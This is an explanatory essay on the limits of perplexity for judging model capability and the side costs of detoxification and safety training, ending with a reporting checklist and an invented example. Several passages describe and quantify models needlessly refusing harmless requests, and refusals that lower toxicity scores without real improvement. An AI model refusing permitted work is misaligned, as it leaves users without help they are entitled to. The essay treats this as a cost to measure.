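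The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), explains that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the loss by changing the design of training or the format of the test. The same objection applies to detoxification, where the choice of context length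 or template can change the perplexity gap.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens without any change in perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability scores at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, so the weak relationship in the OpenAI figures isn't just a result of testing on code.

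Trends in loss and ability can also diverge over time. Researchers at METR found no break in two capability indexes to match the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's loss trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes their tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use a long output. A model that gains more from each extra step of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks with little change in its base model's loss.

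Loss is still useful. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity tracks perceived performance remarkably well, even though it doesn't measure success at tasks. It works best for comparing models that differ in their pretraining, so it is well suited to judging a pretraining filter. Its link to performance is much weaker in later stages, such as fine-tuning and preference training.

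The link between lower loss and greater usefulness can even reverse. The losses in the table are for base models, whereas a detoxification check measures loss with the finished model's own weights. Chat models usually predict web text worse than their base models do, yet most people find them far more useful.

### Safety costs that perplexity misses

A safety-trained model may refuse harmless requests, but perplexity on held-out web pages doesn't measure this because the pages contain no requests to refuse. Placing each page in the assistant's turn barely helps, because a refusal mainly affects the first token. If a model starts refusing 20 percent of harmless requests, the loss on a thousand-token page rises by only 0.0002 nats per token.

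Rathi and Radford found by counting refusals, not by measuring held-out loss, that their model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests. Two models could have the same perplexity on Wikipedia even if their rates of needless refusal were 3 and 91 percent, the lowest and highest in *RefusalBench*.

Refusals also lower the toxicity score. Suppose GPT-2 refused 30 percent of the time at random and otherwise wrote exactly as before. On non-toxic prompts, its risk of a toxic continuation would fall from about 2.6 to 1.8 percent, and its toxicity probability from 0.48 to about 0.37. It would look like a detoxified model with no side cost. Researchers should therefore count refusals and also report toxicity for only the remaining continuations.

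Weaker reasoning is another cost that may barely raise perplexity, because errors accumulate over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time solves 82 percent of such problems. If safety training lowers that rate to 99.8 percent, the model solves only 67 percent. Yet lowering the probability of the correct token from 0.999 to 0.998 raises the loss by 0.001 nats, a fifth of the smallest gap in the 2020 check on GPT-2. Real models notice and repair some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but it can still be large on long tasks.

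Safety training sometimes damages reasoning this badly, as when Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on safety data written by a DeepSeek model. A developer choosing between safety datasets therefore needs reasoning scores. Averages over short multiple-choice tests are a poor substitute because a model can answer many of the questions without a long chain of steps.

Longer tests are also noisy. On 500 problems with a success rate near 65 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for each model, so a loss of 2 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same problems and comparing their results problem by problem reduces the uncertainty, as pairing documents does for perplexity.

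### What to report

A reader can judge the side cost only if the report of a perplexity check includes enough to repeat the calculation and to compare it with something. It should state:

- the test text, its version, the number of documents and tokens, and any reason to think that either model trained on it;
- the loss of both models in nats per token, the loss gap, and a 95 percent interval from resampling documents;
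- the window length and overlap, the treatment of the start token, any chat template and the number format;
- for a method that acts during generation, its strength and whether it was on during scoring, and for an output filter, the share of harmless texts it rejects;
- the gap on non-toxic text, and separately on dialect and on text about minorities;
- the gap from a control run, and how much results vary between training runs;
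- toxicity at the same settings, with the classifier version and the number of continuations per prompt, at several strengths if the method has them;
- task accuracy, including long reasoning problems, and the rate of refusals on harmless requests;
- the equivalent model size, if suitable reference models exist, with their names and losses.

If the report also gives output perplexity, it should name the model that did the scoring and keep the figure in a separate column.

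In an invented example, a developer scores 5,000 recent web pages and finds that detoxification raised the loss from 2.310 to 2.352 nats per token, a gap of 0.042 with an interval from 0.038 to 0.046. A control run on random web documents raised the loss by 0.030. The gap was 0.11 on tweets in African American English, against 0.05 on their standard English translations. Accuracy on 500 reasoning problems fell from 65 to 64 percent, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 2 to 9 percent.

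The average gap is small, and most of it comes from the training procedure, so a lower learning rate might remove much of it. The damage is more than twice as large for dialect as for standard English, and finding the cause requires a separate control run. The one-point drop in reasoning could be due to chance. The extra refusals affect one harmless request in 14, which users would probably notice long before a 4 percent rise in perplexity.
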